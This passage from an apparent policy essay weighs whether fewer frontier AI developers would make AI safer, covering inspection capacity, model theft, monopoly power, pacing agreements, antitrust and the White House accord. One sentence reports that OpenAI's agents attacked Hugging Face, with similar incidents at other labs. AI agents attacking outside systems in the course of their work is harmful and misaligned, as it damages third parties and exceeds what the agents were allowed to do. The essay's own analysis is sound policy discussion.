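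Fewer developers would also take fewer people to inspect. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside each frontier developer, with access similar to an employee's. If each team needed ten people, six developers would need 60 evaluators and three would need 30. Few people have the necessary skills, so having fewer developers to inspect could make inspections more thorough.

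With fewer developers, there would be fewer places to steal a model from. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that startups couldn't protect their most important secrets from China, and he expected the US government to take charge of a single project. But thieves would all target that project, and a successful theft would give away more.

### Reasons to want more

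The most common objection is that a few companies would have too much power. Wheeler and Blakeley both warn that a bust could have this result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the related argument that people should take the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. The race models measure only the risk of an accident or loss of control, so a monopolist that never had an accident would count as perfectly safe, however it used its power.

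A flaw in one model could also affect most of the systems that people use. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford warned in 2021 that every product built on a general-purpose model can inherit its defects. Ordinary software carries a similar risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Having more developers would only partly solve this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Amodei notes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

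Rivals can check each other's work. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the weaknesses they found. If one bought the other, the public and regulators would lose that second opinion. Evaluators such as METR could still test the remaining models, but they depend on developers for access.

Finally, governments may find it hard to restrain a company they depend on. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. If two developers supplied most businesses and the military, a government might hesitate to shut down either one's models. Scherer's objection to covert bailouts involves the same problem, because a government that relaxes its rules to save a company may later have more trouble controlling it.

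### Would a planned slowdown entrench the leaders?

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Amodei's essay in September went further, calling for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the idea of pacing progress.

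Critics replied that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the proposal "functions like a moat". Allyn (2026) reported a similar concern about smaller companies still trying to catch up in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and hadn't delayed its share sale, though it later delayed the sale.

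The critics' argument depends on what the rules limit. Smaller developers could catch up if only the most capable models had to slow down, as the second company does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the leader pauses, but the ranking would stay the same if every developer had to slow down equally. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which reassures Anthropic's investors but also supports the critics' case.

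Expensive tests would most clearly favor large companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory independent testing. A $20 million test would cost Anthropic less than three hours of revenue at its October rate, but it would cost a startup 1 percent of a $2 billion funding round. A rule could reduce this problem by exempting models well below the frontier or having the government pay for the tests.

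On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee, but no limit on speed. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan argues that it therefore wouldn't slow the race, though audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work. In the model, raising each lab's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of compute reduces the risk from 75 to about 54 percent, almost the same effect as losing one of three labs.

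### Is consolidation by crisis a substitute for a plan?

A financial crisis changes which developers are competing but doesn't require any of them to slow down. A planned agreement can change developers' behavior directly without removing any of them from the field. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one version, in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails. According to Lawfare, at least one leading developer has said it would probably slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

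Competition law may make it harder for developers to coordinate a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that developers fear antitrust scrutiny if they work together on safety. A company buying a failing rival can try the failing-firm defense, but healthy rivals that agree to pause have no equally well-established argument. Clearer rules could fix this. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than individual companies, should make decisions about AI's pace.

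Whether a developer survived a crisis would also depend mainly on its money. The cash that would carry Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic through a shock doesn't show how careful they are. Safe Superintelligence has no products to sell, so it could disappear however good its safety research is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind faster ones. A shock could put those companies out of business when that disadvantage was greatest.

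Well-funded developers can be cautious, though, as OpenAI's pause in training suggests. A company that survives a shock with plenty of money can afford to be careful, but it may still choose to race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes conditions in which two rivals keep racing even though the expected result is worse than not building the technology.

### Which survivors would make the field safer?

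The arguments about inspection and theft depend mostly on how many developers remain, while the arguments about racing depend more on which ones do. If Anthropic and Google survived with nearly equal models, for example, they would have a strong reason to race, though Google's stake in Anthropic might weaken it. If Anthropic survived with a year's lead over Meta, it could use some of that time for safety work, but it might also use the lead to gain power that no rival could check.

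A careless leading developer is dangerous even without close competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If such a company were a year ahead, the loss of its rivals would remove pressure to move fast, but also the best chance of a more careful company overtaking it. A shock is therefore most likely to improve safety if it leaves a cautious developer with a clear lead, enough money to slow down, and a government that can still overrule it.
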